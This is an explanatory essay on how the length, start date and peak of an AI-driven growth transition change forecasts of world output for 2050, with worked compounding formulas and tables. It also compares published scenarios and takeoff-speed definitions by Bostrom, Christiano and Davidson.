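# Slow and fast AI takeoff: how the speed of a growth transition changes forecasts of world output

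## Output, growth and the idea of an AI-driven acceleration

In discussions of artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the transition from AI that has little effect on the world to AI whose effect is overwhelming. Some writers measure it by what AI systems can do, and others by the size of the world economy, since machines able to do most human work ought to change how much the world produces. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would add a fraction of a percentage point to that rate or raise it so much that output doubles within a few years, and about how quickly the rate would change. A forecast of output in 2050 depends on how high growth goes, when the rise begins, how long it takes and how long fast growth lasts.

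### What world output measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. If a baker turns $1 of flour into a loaf that sells for $3, GDP includes $3, not $4. Spending can rise just because prices do, so economists remove the effect of price increases to get *real* GDP. If spending rises by 5 percent and prices by 3 percent, real GDP has grown by a little under 2 percent. Gross world product (GWP), also called world GDP, is the total of all countries' real GDP. It leaves out much that people value, such as free online services.

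Adding up countries' output requires converting it to a common currency, usually at either market exchange rates or purchasing-power parity (PPP) rates. Market rates are the rates at which currencies trade. If a haircut costs thirty dollars in Boston and the equivalent of three in Delhi, the Delhi haircut counts as a tenth of the Boston one at market rates. PPP rates correct for this by valuing similar goods and services at similar prices everywhere. Because many services are cheap in poorer countries, PPP gives those countries a larger share of world output than market rates do.

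Poorer countries also tend to grow faster, so the choice of weights changes world growth as well as world size. The International Monetary Fund publishes the most widely used global forecasts, and the April edition of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world growth for 2025 at 3.4 percent with PPP weights and 2.9 percent with market-rate weights. Advanced economies grew by 1.9 percent that year, and emerging and developing economies by about 4.4 percent. Those figures imply that emerging and developing economies make up around 60 percent of world output at PPP, but only a little over 40 percent at market rates. A claim about world growth that leaves out the weights is therefore ambiguous by about half a percentage point, which is as large as some of the effects that economists attribute to AI.

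### Rates, levels and doubling times

The level of output is the amount an economy produces in a year, and the growth rate is the percentage change in that amount from one year to the next. If an economy produces 100 units and grows by 3 percent a year, a new technology that raises growth to 5 percent for a single year leaves output permanently about 2 percent higher than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. A lasting rise to 5 percent would be a growth effect. The gap would keep widening, and after fifty years the economy would produce about 1,150 units instead of 440.

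Doubling times make growth rates easier to compare. If growth compounds once a year at rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3 percent, it doubles in 23.4 years.

With continuous compounding, output grows at every instant, and each increase immediately starts to grow too. After *t* years at rate *r*, output is *e*<sup>*rt*</sup> times its starting level, where *e* is about 2.718, and the doubling time is ln 2 / *r*. At 3 percent, output doubles in 23.1 years, which is close to the figure for annual compounding, so the distinction hardly matters for an ordinary economy.

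The difference between annual and continuous compounding matters at the growth rates people discuss for advanced AI. Growth of 100 percent with annual compounding doubles output in one year. A continuous rate of 100 percent doubles it in a little over eight months and multiplies it by 2.7 over the full year. Official statistics use annual rates, while growth theorists usually write in continuous time, so a reader comparing the two has to check which kind of rate a figure like "30 percent" is.

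### Capital, labour and technology

Economists describe where output comes from with a production function, a rule that gives the output obtainable from a given set of inputs. The most familiar version is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about a third in practice. If an economy doubles both its capital and its labour, output doubles. If it doubles only its capital, output rises by about 26 percent, because each additional machine has fewer workers to go with it.

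The term *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists can't observe it directly, so they subtract from output growth the part that growth in capital and labour can account for, and call the remainder TFP growth. Suppose capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. With α at one third, the two inputs contribute about 1.7 points of growth, so if output grew by 2.7 percent, TFP grew by about 1 percent. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes the effects of better technology but also of better management, shifts of workers between industries, and measurement error.

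Unlike other inputs, an idea can be used by many people at once, which matters a great deal for growth. An interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) illustrates the difference with computers. A firm must buy a hundred computers for a hundred users, but once somebody has found a better way of organising the work, all hundred can use it at the same time. Economists call ideas *non-rival* for this reason.

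How much additional machines can raise output depends on whether they can do what workers do. The elasticity of substitution measures this. It is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. In the formula above, it is exactly one. If it is below one, the scarce input limits total output. A delivery firm with ten drivers, for example, gains almost nothing from its hundredth van. If it is above one, firms can keep expanding by adding machines even if the number of workers never changes. In the limiting case of perfect substitutes, total output is the sum of what machines and workers each produce. A self-driving van would be close to that limit.

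*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, cites evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today is no higher than one. In that case, capital alone cannot sustain growth. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker about 2 percent more effective each year since the Industrial Revolution. In the formula above, that corresponds to TFP growth of about 1.3 percent a year, with capital accumulation supplying the rest of the growth in output per worker. The review's central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself.

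### The historical record

Sustained growth of several percent a year is recent. The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025) gives the average growth rates below for world output, and the doubling times follow from those rates.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 centuries before 1700 | 0.1% | about 690 years |
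| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | about 140 years |
| End of the 19th century | 1.9% | about 37 years |
| 20th century (average) | 2.8% | about 25 years |

The Economist says output takes "nearly a millennium" to double at the first of these rates, which does not match 0.1 percent. The most likely explanation is rounding, since a rate of 0.075 percent rounds to 0.1 and doubles output in about 920 years. The difference is large over 1,700 years, with 0.1 percent a year multiplying output by about 5.5 and 0.075 percent multiplying it by about 3.6.

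The uncertainty in the underlying estimates is much larger than the error from rounding. No government compiled national accounts in 1700 or in Roman times, so economic historians multiply estimates of population by estimates of output per person. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines one such series, published by the economist Bradford DeLong. It finds the series plausible but calls its early figures for output per person "crude", and notes that the economist Robin Hanson has disputed the population figures for the period before 10,000 BC. AI Impacts leaves out another version of the series, which DeLong adjusted for the growing variety of goods. How much richer people are now than in 1700 depends partly on how much one values having antibiotics and telephones at all, and neither had a price in 1700 because neither existed.

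Growth before 1700 almost certainly averaged far below 1 percent a year, even if the historical estimates contain large errors. If estimated output in the year 1 is wrong by a factor of two, the average growth rate up to 1700 changes by only 0.04 percentage points, because the error is spread over so many centuries. The estimates are still too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.05 percent from 0.15 percent. Errors matter more over shorter periods. An error of 20 percent in how much output rose between 1700 and 1820 would move the estimated annual growth rate for that period, 0.5 percent, by about 0.15 percentage points. DeLong's series also shows a very long acceleration, which AI Impacts reports slowed during the twentieth century and reversed over roughly the last fifty years of the data.

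Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that world output has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, but output per person at the economic frontier, meaning in the richest countries, has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. In the United States, the usual example of a frontier economy, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year, which doubles income every 35 years. That rate has persisted through electrification, the car and the computer.

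Steady growth in the United States is compatible with accelerating growth worldwide. World output is the number of people times output per person, and for most of history much of the increase came from population growth. Later, countries that had barely been growing began to industrialise, which raised the world's average growth rate without changing the American one. But the two records suggest different expectations. The American growth rate has been steady since 1870 despite several major new technologies. Trammell and Korinek take the longer view, in which steady exponential growth is a recent anomaly and growth that accelerated once could do so again. Whether it is reasonable to extrapolate the older acceleration depends on its cause, which cannot be determined from growth rates alone.

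### The present baseline and the range of claims

Any forecast of an AI-driven acceleration needs a baseline. The IMF's October 2026 forecasts put world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025, 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027 (Business Standard, *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook*, 2026). Growth dips in 2026 because of an energy shock from the war in the Middle East, though strong investment in AI infrastructure partly offsets the shock.

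The IMF expects no great change in growth after 2027. Its October report describes medium-term prospects as "lackluster", according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). In the April edition, it projected average growth of 3.1 percent a year for 2028–31, down from 3.7 percent in 2000–19, and attributed the decline mainly to slower growth in China. At 3.1 percent a year, world output would be 36 percent larger after ten years and would double in about 23.

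This baseline includes companies' spending on data centres and chips, so it is not quite a forecast of a world without AI. The October forecasts do assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports. The April forecast left out any direct effect of AI on productivity, because adoption was still modest in many sectors. The baseline is therefore a fairly good forecast for a world in which AI turns out to be an investment boom and little else.

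Estimates of what AI might add to that path differ enormously. The IMF estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth in the medium term. The Economist cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, that AI will raise world GDP by no more than 1 to 2 percent over a decade. The same article reports predictions from Silicon Valley of annual growth of 20 to 30 percent or more. Davidson uses the term "explosive growth" only for rates above 30 percent. In the most extreme scenarios, world output doubles every year, which would multiply it about a thousandfold over a decade.

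## How the length of the transition changes the GDP forecast

Two forecasters who agree that AI will eventually raise growth to 30 percent a year can still differ more than thirtyfold on world output in 2050 if one expects the rise to take three years and the other expects thirty. The gap comes from compounding, and calculating it doesn't require any view about AI.

### From growth rates to output

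Suppose output starts at *Y*(0) and grows at a continuous rate *g*(*t*), which can change from one moment to the next. Over a very short interval *dt*, output rises by the fraction *g*(*t*)*dt*, which amounts to multiplying it by *e*<sup>*g*(*t*)*dt*</sup>. Multiplying all these small factors together means adding their exponents, so output at date *T* is

$$Y(T) = Y(0)\,\exp\left(\int_0^T g(t)\,dt\right)$$

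The integral is the sum of the growth rates, or the area under a graph of growth against time. If growth is 3 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third, the rates sum to 33 percent and output ends at *e*<sup>0.33</sup>, or 1.39, times its starting level. Reversing the order of the rates would give the same final level but more output along the way. A forecast for a single date therefore depends only on the average growth rate up to that date.

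Annual growth rates, unlike continuous ones, can't be added across years. The yearly factors have to be multiplied, so annual rates of 3, 10 and 20 percent give 1.03 × 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.36, or total growth of 36 percent. The worked examples here use continuous rates unless otherwise noted. A continuous rate of 30 percent would appear in official statistics as 35 percent a year.

### A rise from 3 to 30 percent

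Take a world economy growing at 3 percent a year, roughly what the IMF expects. From 2026, growth climbs in a straight line to 30 percent and then stays there. Call the baseline rate *b*, the peak rate *p* and the transition length *L*. During the climb, growth averages halfway between *b* and *p*, so the economy gets only half the extra growth that an immediate jump would have given it. For any date *T* years after the start, once the climb is over,

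$$\ln\frac{Y(T)}{Y(0)} = bT + (p-b)\left(T-\frac{L}{2}\right)$$

For 2050, *T* is 24. With a ten-year rise, the baseline contributes 0.03 × 24 = 0.72 and the extra growth contributes 0.27 × 19 = 5.13. The total is 5.85, so output is *e*<sup>5.85</sup>, or about 347, times its 2026 level. A thirty-year rise is still under way in 2050, with growth at 24.6 percent, so the extra growth contributes the area of a triangle, 0.27 × 24² / (2 × 30) = 2.59. Adding the baseline gives 3.31, which puts output at about 27 times its 2026 level.

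| Length of the rise | Output in 2031, peak 30% | Output in 2036, peak 30% | Output in 2050, peak 30% | Output in 2050, peak 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.0 | 13.4 | 893 | 9.9 |
| 10 years | 1.6 | 5.2 | 347 | 7.8 |
| 30 years | 1.3 | 2.1 | 27 | 4.0 |
| No acceleration | 1.16 | 1.35 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

*All figures are multiples of output in 2026.*

The larger multiples are hard to believe when converted to dollars. Gallup, citing the IMF, puts world GDP in 2025 at $120 trillion, and 347 times that is about $42 quadrillion a year. Anyone who finds this absurd probably doubts, reasonably, that growth could stay at 30 percent for fourteen years. Making the rise in growth a few years longer would barely make the result more believable.

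Once both rises are complete, two paths with the same peak stay a fixed ratio apart. Subtracting one version of the formula from the other leaves

$$\frac{Y_{\text{short}}}{Y_{\text{long}}} = \exp\left(\frac{(p-b)(L_{\text{long}}-L_{\text{short}})}{2}\right)$$

If growth rises to 30 percent, world output in 2050 and every year after is 2.6 (*e*<sup>0.945</sup>) times as large with a three-year transition as with a ten-year one. If growth rises to 10 percent, the ratio is only 1.28. In both cases, the absolute gap keeps widening because both economies keep growing.

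An economy growing at 30 percent a year takes a little over three years to multiply its output by 2.6. The world with the ten-year rise therefore has the same output in 2050 as the world with the three-year rise had in late 2046. In general, the slower path lags by (1 − *b*/*p*) times half the difference in length between the two transitions, so the lag is always less than half of that difference. I think the lag is the most useful way to read such comparisons, because the ratio of outputs mostly reflects how fast both economies are growing by then.

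The straight-line rise in growth is a simplifying assumption. Any rise that is symmetrical about its midpoint, such as an S-shaped curve, gives the same final output because the area under the growth curve is the same. A lopsided rise changes final output: if the extra growth rises with the square of elapsed time, so that most of it arrives late in the ten years, output in 2050 is about 221 times its 2026 level instead of 347.

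Economists have also compared fast and slow transitions using a full economic model that calculates growth. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy in which machines take over every task within either 20 years or 5. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do all the work people do. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the two lengths match the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI. Growth takes off sooner in the five-year case because labour stops being scarce sooner.

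Growth in the twenty-year scenario settles at about 18 percent a year. In the five-year scenario, output doubles every four years, which is nearly the same rate, according to a summary quoted in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a compilation of published estimates. If growth rises from 2 percent to 18 percent in both scenarios, and one transition is fifteen years shorter, the ratio formula implies that the economy with the shorter transition will permanently have about three times the output of the other. This figure is rough because growth in the model does not rise in a straight line.

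### Two meanings of duration

A phrase like "a ten-year takeoff" can mean that growth takes ten years to reach its new rate (the transition length) or that fast growth lasts ten years before it fades (the period of fast growth). A longer transition lowers the GDP forecast, while a longer period of fast growth raises it.

Suppose growth jumps to 30 percent immediately in 2026, stays there for a while and then drops back to 3 percent. If the boom lasts three years, output in 2050 is 4.6 times its 2026 level. If it lasts ten years, output is 31 times. When the same numbers describe the length of a rise to a permanent 30 percent, the multiples are 893 and 347. The longer duration gives more output in one case and less in the other, and the two "three-year" forecasts differ by a factor of almost 200. (One common definition of slow takeoff uses neither duration, and asks whether output doubles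 over four years before it first doubles in one.)

A longer rise lowers output if growth stays at its peak through the forecast date, but it can raise output if the peak lasts a fixed number of years. If growth stays at 30 percent for exactly five years after the rise and then returns to 3 percent, a three-year rise gives a 2050 multiple of 12 and a ten-year rise gives 31, because the slower climb adds years of above-normal growth without shortening the peak. If the boom instead has to end on a particular date, say because some resource runs out in 2041, the longer rise lowers output again.

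A forecaster needs to say when fast growth ends as well as when it begins. The end date hardly matters for a forecast of output soon after the start, when the boom would still be going on, but it can matter more than anything else for a forecast of 2050. Each additional year at a peak growth rate of 30 percent raises final output by 31 percent.

### Peak, start date and length

The start date enters the formula in almost the same way as the length. If the rise begins *s* years from now, *T* − *L*/2 becomes *T* − *s* − *L*/2. The midpoint of the rise is *s* + *L*/2 years from now, and once the rise is complete, output depends on its timing only through that midpoint. A twenty-year rise that begins in 2026 and an instantaneous jump in 2036 both have a midpoint in 2036, so both put output in 2050 at 90 times the 2026 level.

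Someone who expects a slow transition may forecast more output in 2050 than someone who expects a fast one, if the slow transition starts earlier. A ten-year rise to 30 percent growth that begins in 2026 multiplies output by 347 by 2050, while a three-year rise to the same rate that begins in 2036 multiplies it by 60.

The next table starts from the ten-year rise and changes one assumption at a time.

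| Change | Effect on 2050 output, peak 30% | Effect on 2050 output, peak 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Peak one percentage point lower | −17% | −17% |
| Start one year later | −24% | −7% |
| Rise one year longer | −13% | −3% |
| Baseline half a point lower, same peak | −2.5% | −2.5% |

Delaying the start of the transition by a year reduces 2050 output about twice as much as making the transition a year longer. How either compares with a percentage point of peak growth depends on how uncertain each assumption is. Published views of the peak range from barely above 3 percent to 30 percent or more, which changes the 2050 multiple from about 2 to 347. Lowering the peak from 30 to 20 percent divides 2050 output by 6.7, about the same effect as starting seven years later or making the transition fourteen years longer. For most purposes, the start date is the next most important assumption. With a 30 percent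 peak and a ten-year rise, moving the start from 2026 to 2046 reduces the multiple from 347 to 2.5, because growth has barely begun to rise by 2050.

The baseline growth rate deserves less attention in fast scenarios than it usually gets, because economies spend little time growing at that rate. In a forecast without any acceleration, it determines all of the growth. Gallup's analysts expect world growth to average 2.5 percent a year and output to reach about $220 trillion in 2050. At 3 percent, output would reach about $250 trillion.

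The length of the transition also matters little when the peak growth rate is low. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models one scenario in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier digital technology did and another in which it sets off a new industrial revolution. For comparison with the second, the paper starts from growth in output per person of 1.8 percent a year, the rate for 2100 in a standard climate–economy model called DICE. It multiplies this by 2.08 to 2.5, the factors by which past industrial revolutions raised growth, and gets 3.7 to 4.5 percent a year. If growth rose to 4.5 percent over ten years instead of three, output would be only about 9 percent lower. Writers who call AI "a new industrial revolution" may mean a rate like this or one several times higher, and the length of the transition makes much difference only at the higher rate.

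### When the total gain is fixed

In the cases so far, a longer transition leads to the same growth rate, but later. AI might instead provide a fixed total gain in output, in which case the length of the transition would affect only how quickly that gain arrives. This might happen if the economy has a limited number of tasks to automate.

Suppose AI makes output ten times as large as it would otherwise have been. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so spreading the gain evenly over 5 years adds 46 percentage points to the continuous annual growth rate. Spreading it over 20 years adds 11.5 points, and over 50 years it adds 4.6. In each case, growth then returns to the 3 percent baseline.

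| Years to collect the gain | Output after 25 years | Output after 50 years | Total output over 50 years | Total discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 45 | 1,128 | 287 |
| 20 | 21 | 45 | 1,005 | 211 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 45 | 576 | 103 |
| No gain | 2.1 | 4.5 | 116 | 32 |

*Levels are multiples of starting output. Totals are in years of starting output.*

After fifty years, all three economies with the gain have the same annual output, but the five-year economy has produced almost twice as much in total as the fifty-year one. Discounting, which counts output as worth less the later it arrives, raises this ratio to 2.8.

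A forecast of GDP in a single year can easily miss the effect of the transition's speed. After 25 years, the five-year and twenty-year economies have identical output, so someone looking only at that year would conclude that speed had made no difference. Growth rates exaggerate the difference, since 46 points a year looks like a different kind of event from 4.6 even though both lead to the same level of output. A peak growth rate alone doesn't show whether a forecast describes a permanently faster economy or a one-off gain that arrives quickly.

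### Mean and median forecasts

Most forecasters are unsure which path the world will take, and because growth compounds, their forecast can depend heavily on whether they report the mean or the median. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance to steady 3 percent growth and a 20 percent chance to the ten-year rise to 30 percent. World output in 2050 would be either 2.05 or 347 times its starting level. The probability-weighted mean of these multiples is 0.8 × 2.05 + 0.2 × 347, or about 71. The median is 2.05, because more than half of the probability is on the baseline.

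Neither number describes this person's view well. The mean puts 2050 output at 71 times its 2026 level, which they consider impossible because output is nowhere near that level on either path. The median does not reflect the 20 percent chance at all, and it would stay the same if that chance rose to 49 percent.

The mean is also very sensitive to the details of the unlikely fast path. If the rise on that path takes three years instead of ten, the mean goes from 71 to 180 and the median stays the same. If the chance of the fast path is 1 percent instead of 20, the mean is still 5.5, more than two and a half times the baseline. Forecasters who put that chance at 1 percent will report quite different means from those who put it at 0.1 percent, and data on current growth are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

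Averaging growth rates instead of output levels gives another forecast. Over the 24 years, growth averages 3 percent on one path and 24.4 percent on the other, and the probability-weighted average is about 7.3 percent. Compounding at that rate multiplies output by 5.7. The same beliefs can therefore produce a forecast of 2, 6 or 71 times current output, depending on how they are summarized. Survey answers about expected growth and expected output can imply different forecasts even when the respondents' beliefs are identical.

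Mean output can be a misleading forecast when some of the possible outcomes are extreme. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that includes one path on which US output per person rises without limit and another on which it falls to zero because humanity is extinct. Assigning any probability to infinite output in 2050 makes mean output infinite. On the chart's middle path, productivity grows about 0.3 percentage points faster, which would make output about 7 percent higher after 24 years. It is more sensible to report the probability of each path and the output on it.

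### From one country to the world

Many published forecasts are for the United States. An American boom would raise world growth much less than it raised American growth, because world growth is the average of countries' growth rates, weighted by their shares of world output. The United States produces about 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates, according to Gallup. If it grew 15 percent a year while every other country grew 3 percent, world growth would start at about 6.1 percent (0.26 × 15 + 0.74 × 3).

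World growth would keep rising because the faster economy's share of output keeps growing. After ten years, the American economy would be about four times its initial size and the rest of the world's about 1.3 times, giving the United States 51 percent of world output. World growth would then be about 9.2 percent, and after twenty years it would be about 12 percent. The world's transition would therefore take decades, even though the American one happened overnight and no country's growth rate changed after that.

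With PPP weights the American share of world output would be smaller, and if it were 15 percent instead of 26, world growth would begin at 4.8 percent. At market exchange rates, where the share is 26 percent, a forecast that AI will add one percentage point to American growth implies only about a quarter of a point for the world, unless other countries gain too.

Other countries might well gain by selling to the booming economy, buying cheaper goods from it and adopting the same technology. The example holds prices and exchange rates fixed, which is a strong assumption when one economy quadruples in a decade. But there is some reason to expect uneven growth at first. The IMF's October 2026 report, as The Korea Times describes it, attributes 95 percent of global growth to 32 countries, compared with 54 in its April assessment. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters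 of net demand for imports of chips and other AI-related equipment. The energy shock from the war in the Middle East explains part of the concentration, so these figures don't isolate AI's effect.

### Published scenarios for 2050

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) turn several well-known views of AI into scenarios for world output per person. They start from a historical growth trend of 2.07 percent a year, estimated from 1950–2024 data, and give a growth rate for each year of each scenario. Compounding these annual rates gives the multiples in the last column.

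| Scenario and its origin | Growth of world output per person | 2050 level relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% throughout | 1.67 |
| Modest growth (Acemoglu) | 2.19% from 2026 | 1.72 |
| Widespread adoption (Goldman Sachs) | 2.74% in 2026–35, then 2.07% | 1.78 |
| Baseline AGI (Korinek and Suh) | Straight-line rise from 2.07% to 18% over 2026–45, then 18% | about 15 |
| Intelligence explosion (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | 2.07% in 2026, 15% in 2027, 30% from 2028 | about 490 |

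If population grows, total output would rise somewhat more in each case. Another scenario is based on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Output follows the Baseline AGI path until 2030, then drops to zero in 2031 because humanity is extinct. Growth on that path is about 5.4 percent in 2030, close to the 5 percent Yudkowsky has said he expects just before everyone dies.

The top three paths in the table are similar. Goldman Sachs's estimate is more than five times Acemoglu's, yet the two paths differ by less than 4 percent in output per person in 2050. This is partly because O'Neill and colleagues return the Goldman Sachs path to trend after ten years but keep Acemoglu's additional 0.12 points until 2050, although both sources describe a ten-year gain. Extending Acemoglu's gain turns a level effect into a growth effect. Ending it after ten years would lower the multiple from 1.72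 to 1.69. That difference is small, but so is the whole effect of AI in this scenario, and extending the gain to 2050 more than doubles it.

The multiples for the two AGI paths differ by a factor of 32, due to both the peak growth rate and the speed of the transition. Lowering the Aschenbrenner path's peak to 18 percent without changing its timing reduces its multiple from 490 to 53, a factor of 9. Then replacing its abrupt rise with the twenty-year one reduces the multiple to 15, a further factor of 3.5. Making the changes in the opposite order gives factors of about 4.5 for the peak and 7 for the speed. The gap can't be divided uniquely between the two, because a faster transition multiplies output by more when it leads to a higher growth rate.

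I would put more weight on a third difference, how long fast growth lasts. O'Neill and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner on growth rates that the economy might reach by the end of this decade, but they add the assumption that growth then stays at 30 percent until 2050. If growth stayed at that rate only until the end of 2035 and then fell back to trend, output per person in 2050 would be about 13 times its 2025 level, less than on the slower Baseline AGI path.

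### The "quadrillion-dollar" gap

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, applies the growth rates from nine forecasts to US GDP and writes that the gap between them "nears a quadrillion dollars" (a thousand trillion) as early as 2035. This could mean the gap in output for 2035 alone or the total gap over the decade, which are very different claims.

Cunningham's forecasts overlap heavily with Shenk's. The highest is 30 percent a year, from the GATE model by the research group Epoch AI, and the lowest is Acemoglu's, which adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The starting level is $31.49 trillion, US GDP at the end of 2025 according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026). Shenk assumes 2 percent growth without AI.

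If that starting level is for 2026 and growth begins in 2027, US GDP in 2035 is about $334 trillion on the high path and $38 trillion on the low one, a gap of about $300 trillion. The yearly gaps from 2026 to 2035 add up to $996 trillion, so the claimed quadrillion is very close to the cumulative gap and far more than the gap for 2035 alone. If growth starts a year earlier, the 2035 gap rises to about $395 trillion, still far short of a quadrillion, and the cumulative gap rises to about $1,390 trillion.

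If world GDP is $120 trillion a year, the quadrillion-dollar gap equals a little over eight years of current global output. Shenk overstates it as more than a decade.

The more serious problem is that this calculation assumes no transition. Cunningham describes GATE as predicting annual growth of 30 percent by 2035, but the high path assumes 30 percent from the first year. If growth instead rises in a straight line from 2 percent in 2026 to 30 percent in 2035, US GDP in 2035 is about $132 trillion, and the cumulative gap shrinks by nearly three-quarters, from $996 trillion to about $270 trillion, even though the growth rate in 2035 is the same. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent needs the same correction, since the economy in their baseline scenario takes about twenty years to reach it.

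The gap also depends heavily on one forecast, GATE. Without it, the highest growth rate is Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, and the cumulative gap is about $395 trillion even if growth jumps to that rate at once. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect the model's result himself. Cunningham quotes him as saying that he doesn't predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, and that his own timelines for such growth are longer.

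## What counts as a slow or a fast takeoff

Many forecasters predict a "slow takeoff" or a "fast takeoff" without giving a number of years. Under one common definition, based on output, a takeoff can count as slow even if the world economy takes less than three years to go from ordinary growth to doubling every year.

### Definitions by capability and by output

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined three speeds of takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days, according to the summary in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The essay *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that these periods run from when AI reaches human level to when it becomes superintelligent. The definition doesn't depend on economic output, so a fast takeoff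 could finish before anyone had sold anything the AI made.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on output instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on. He chose output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

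Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures capability and output separately. For capability, he counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year and there were enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Cognitive tasks include parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, but not the physical work of fixing it.

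For output, Davidson measures takeoff speed by how many years GDP growth takes to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent, excluding growth that is just recovery from a war or disaster. He also compares successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Davidson would call this example fast because of the ratio of 4, but Christiano would call it slow because the eight-year doubling comes before the two-year one, which comes before the one-year one.

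The definitions diverge more when AI capability and economic output change at different speeds. Suppose AI systems go from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them in three years and become superintelligent a year later, but licensing rules and a shortage of factories spread the rise in economic growth over twenty years. This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Now suppose AI takes thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence, and laws keep it out of the economy until the end of that period, when growth jumps within months to more than 100 percent a year. Bostrom's definition would make this takeoff slow, while Christiano's would make it fast.

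### How quick a slow takeoff can be

Christiano's test is easier to pass than the word "slow" suggests. Suppose continuous growth rises linearly from 3 percent, reaches 69.3 percent (ln 2, the rate at which output doubles in a year) after *L* years, and keeps rising. Because the rise is linear, total growth over a year equals the rate at the middle of that year. The first one-year doubling is therefore centred on the moment when growth reaches 69.3 percent, so it begins *L* − ½ years after the rise starts.

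The four-year doubling has to finish by then. If the two intervals could overlap, nearly every takeoff would be slow, because a year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year interval in which output doubles, unless output fell beforehand. The four years just before the one-year doubling offer the best chance of passing. With *b* for the baseline rate, they contain 4*b* of ordinary growth plus a triangle of extra growth, so the path passes if

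$$4b+\frac{(\ln 2-b)\left(L-\tfrac12\right)^2}{2L}\;\ge\;\ln 2$$

With *b* at 0.03, this simplifies to (*L* − ½)²/*L* ≥ 1.73, so *L* must be at least about 2.6 years. The formula assumes that the climb begins within the four years, and longer climbs pass more easily. In a world that only just passes, output grows by 3, 3, 21 and 55 percent in the four years before it doubles in a single year, and only the last two of those figures would look unusual.

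How long the climb must take to pass the test depends on its shape. If growth levels off at exactly 69.3 percent, the first one-year doubling begins half a year later, and a climb of 1.7 years is long enough. If the extra growth rises with the square of elapsed time, the climb must take 3.9 years. Christiano's eight-before-two version is much stricter. On the straight-line path, it requires growth to take about 9.7 years to reach 69.3 percent, so a five-year climb that passes the four-before-one version would fail this one.

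The classification also depends on how high growth peaks. Output doubles in four years at a continuous growth rate of 17.3 percent, and in one year at 69.3 percent. If growth peaks below 17.3 percent, neither doubling happens, and the takeoff counts as neither slow nor fast. If growth peaks between the two rates and stays there, the takeoff is slow, even if growth jumps to the peak overnight. All the earlier example paths to 30 percent are therefore slow, whether the rise takes three years or thirty.

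| Growth path from a 3% baseline | Christiano's four-before-one test | Years from 5% to 20% growth | Last ordinary doubling time ÷ next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 30% overnight and stays there | Slow | 0 | 10 |
| Passes 69% after 2 years | Fast | 0.4 | 12 |
| Passes 69% after 3 years | Slow | 0.6 | 10 |
| Passes 69% after 10 years | Slow | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Passes 69% after 20 years | Slow | 4.0 | 4.1 |

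*The third column uses annual growth rates. The last column starts a new doubling when growth begins to rise; starting at another date would change the ratios somewhat.*

Four of these five paths are slow on Christiano's test, but all five are fast by Davidson's ratio.

### Would weaker AI speed up growth first?

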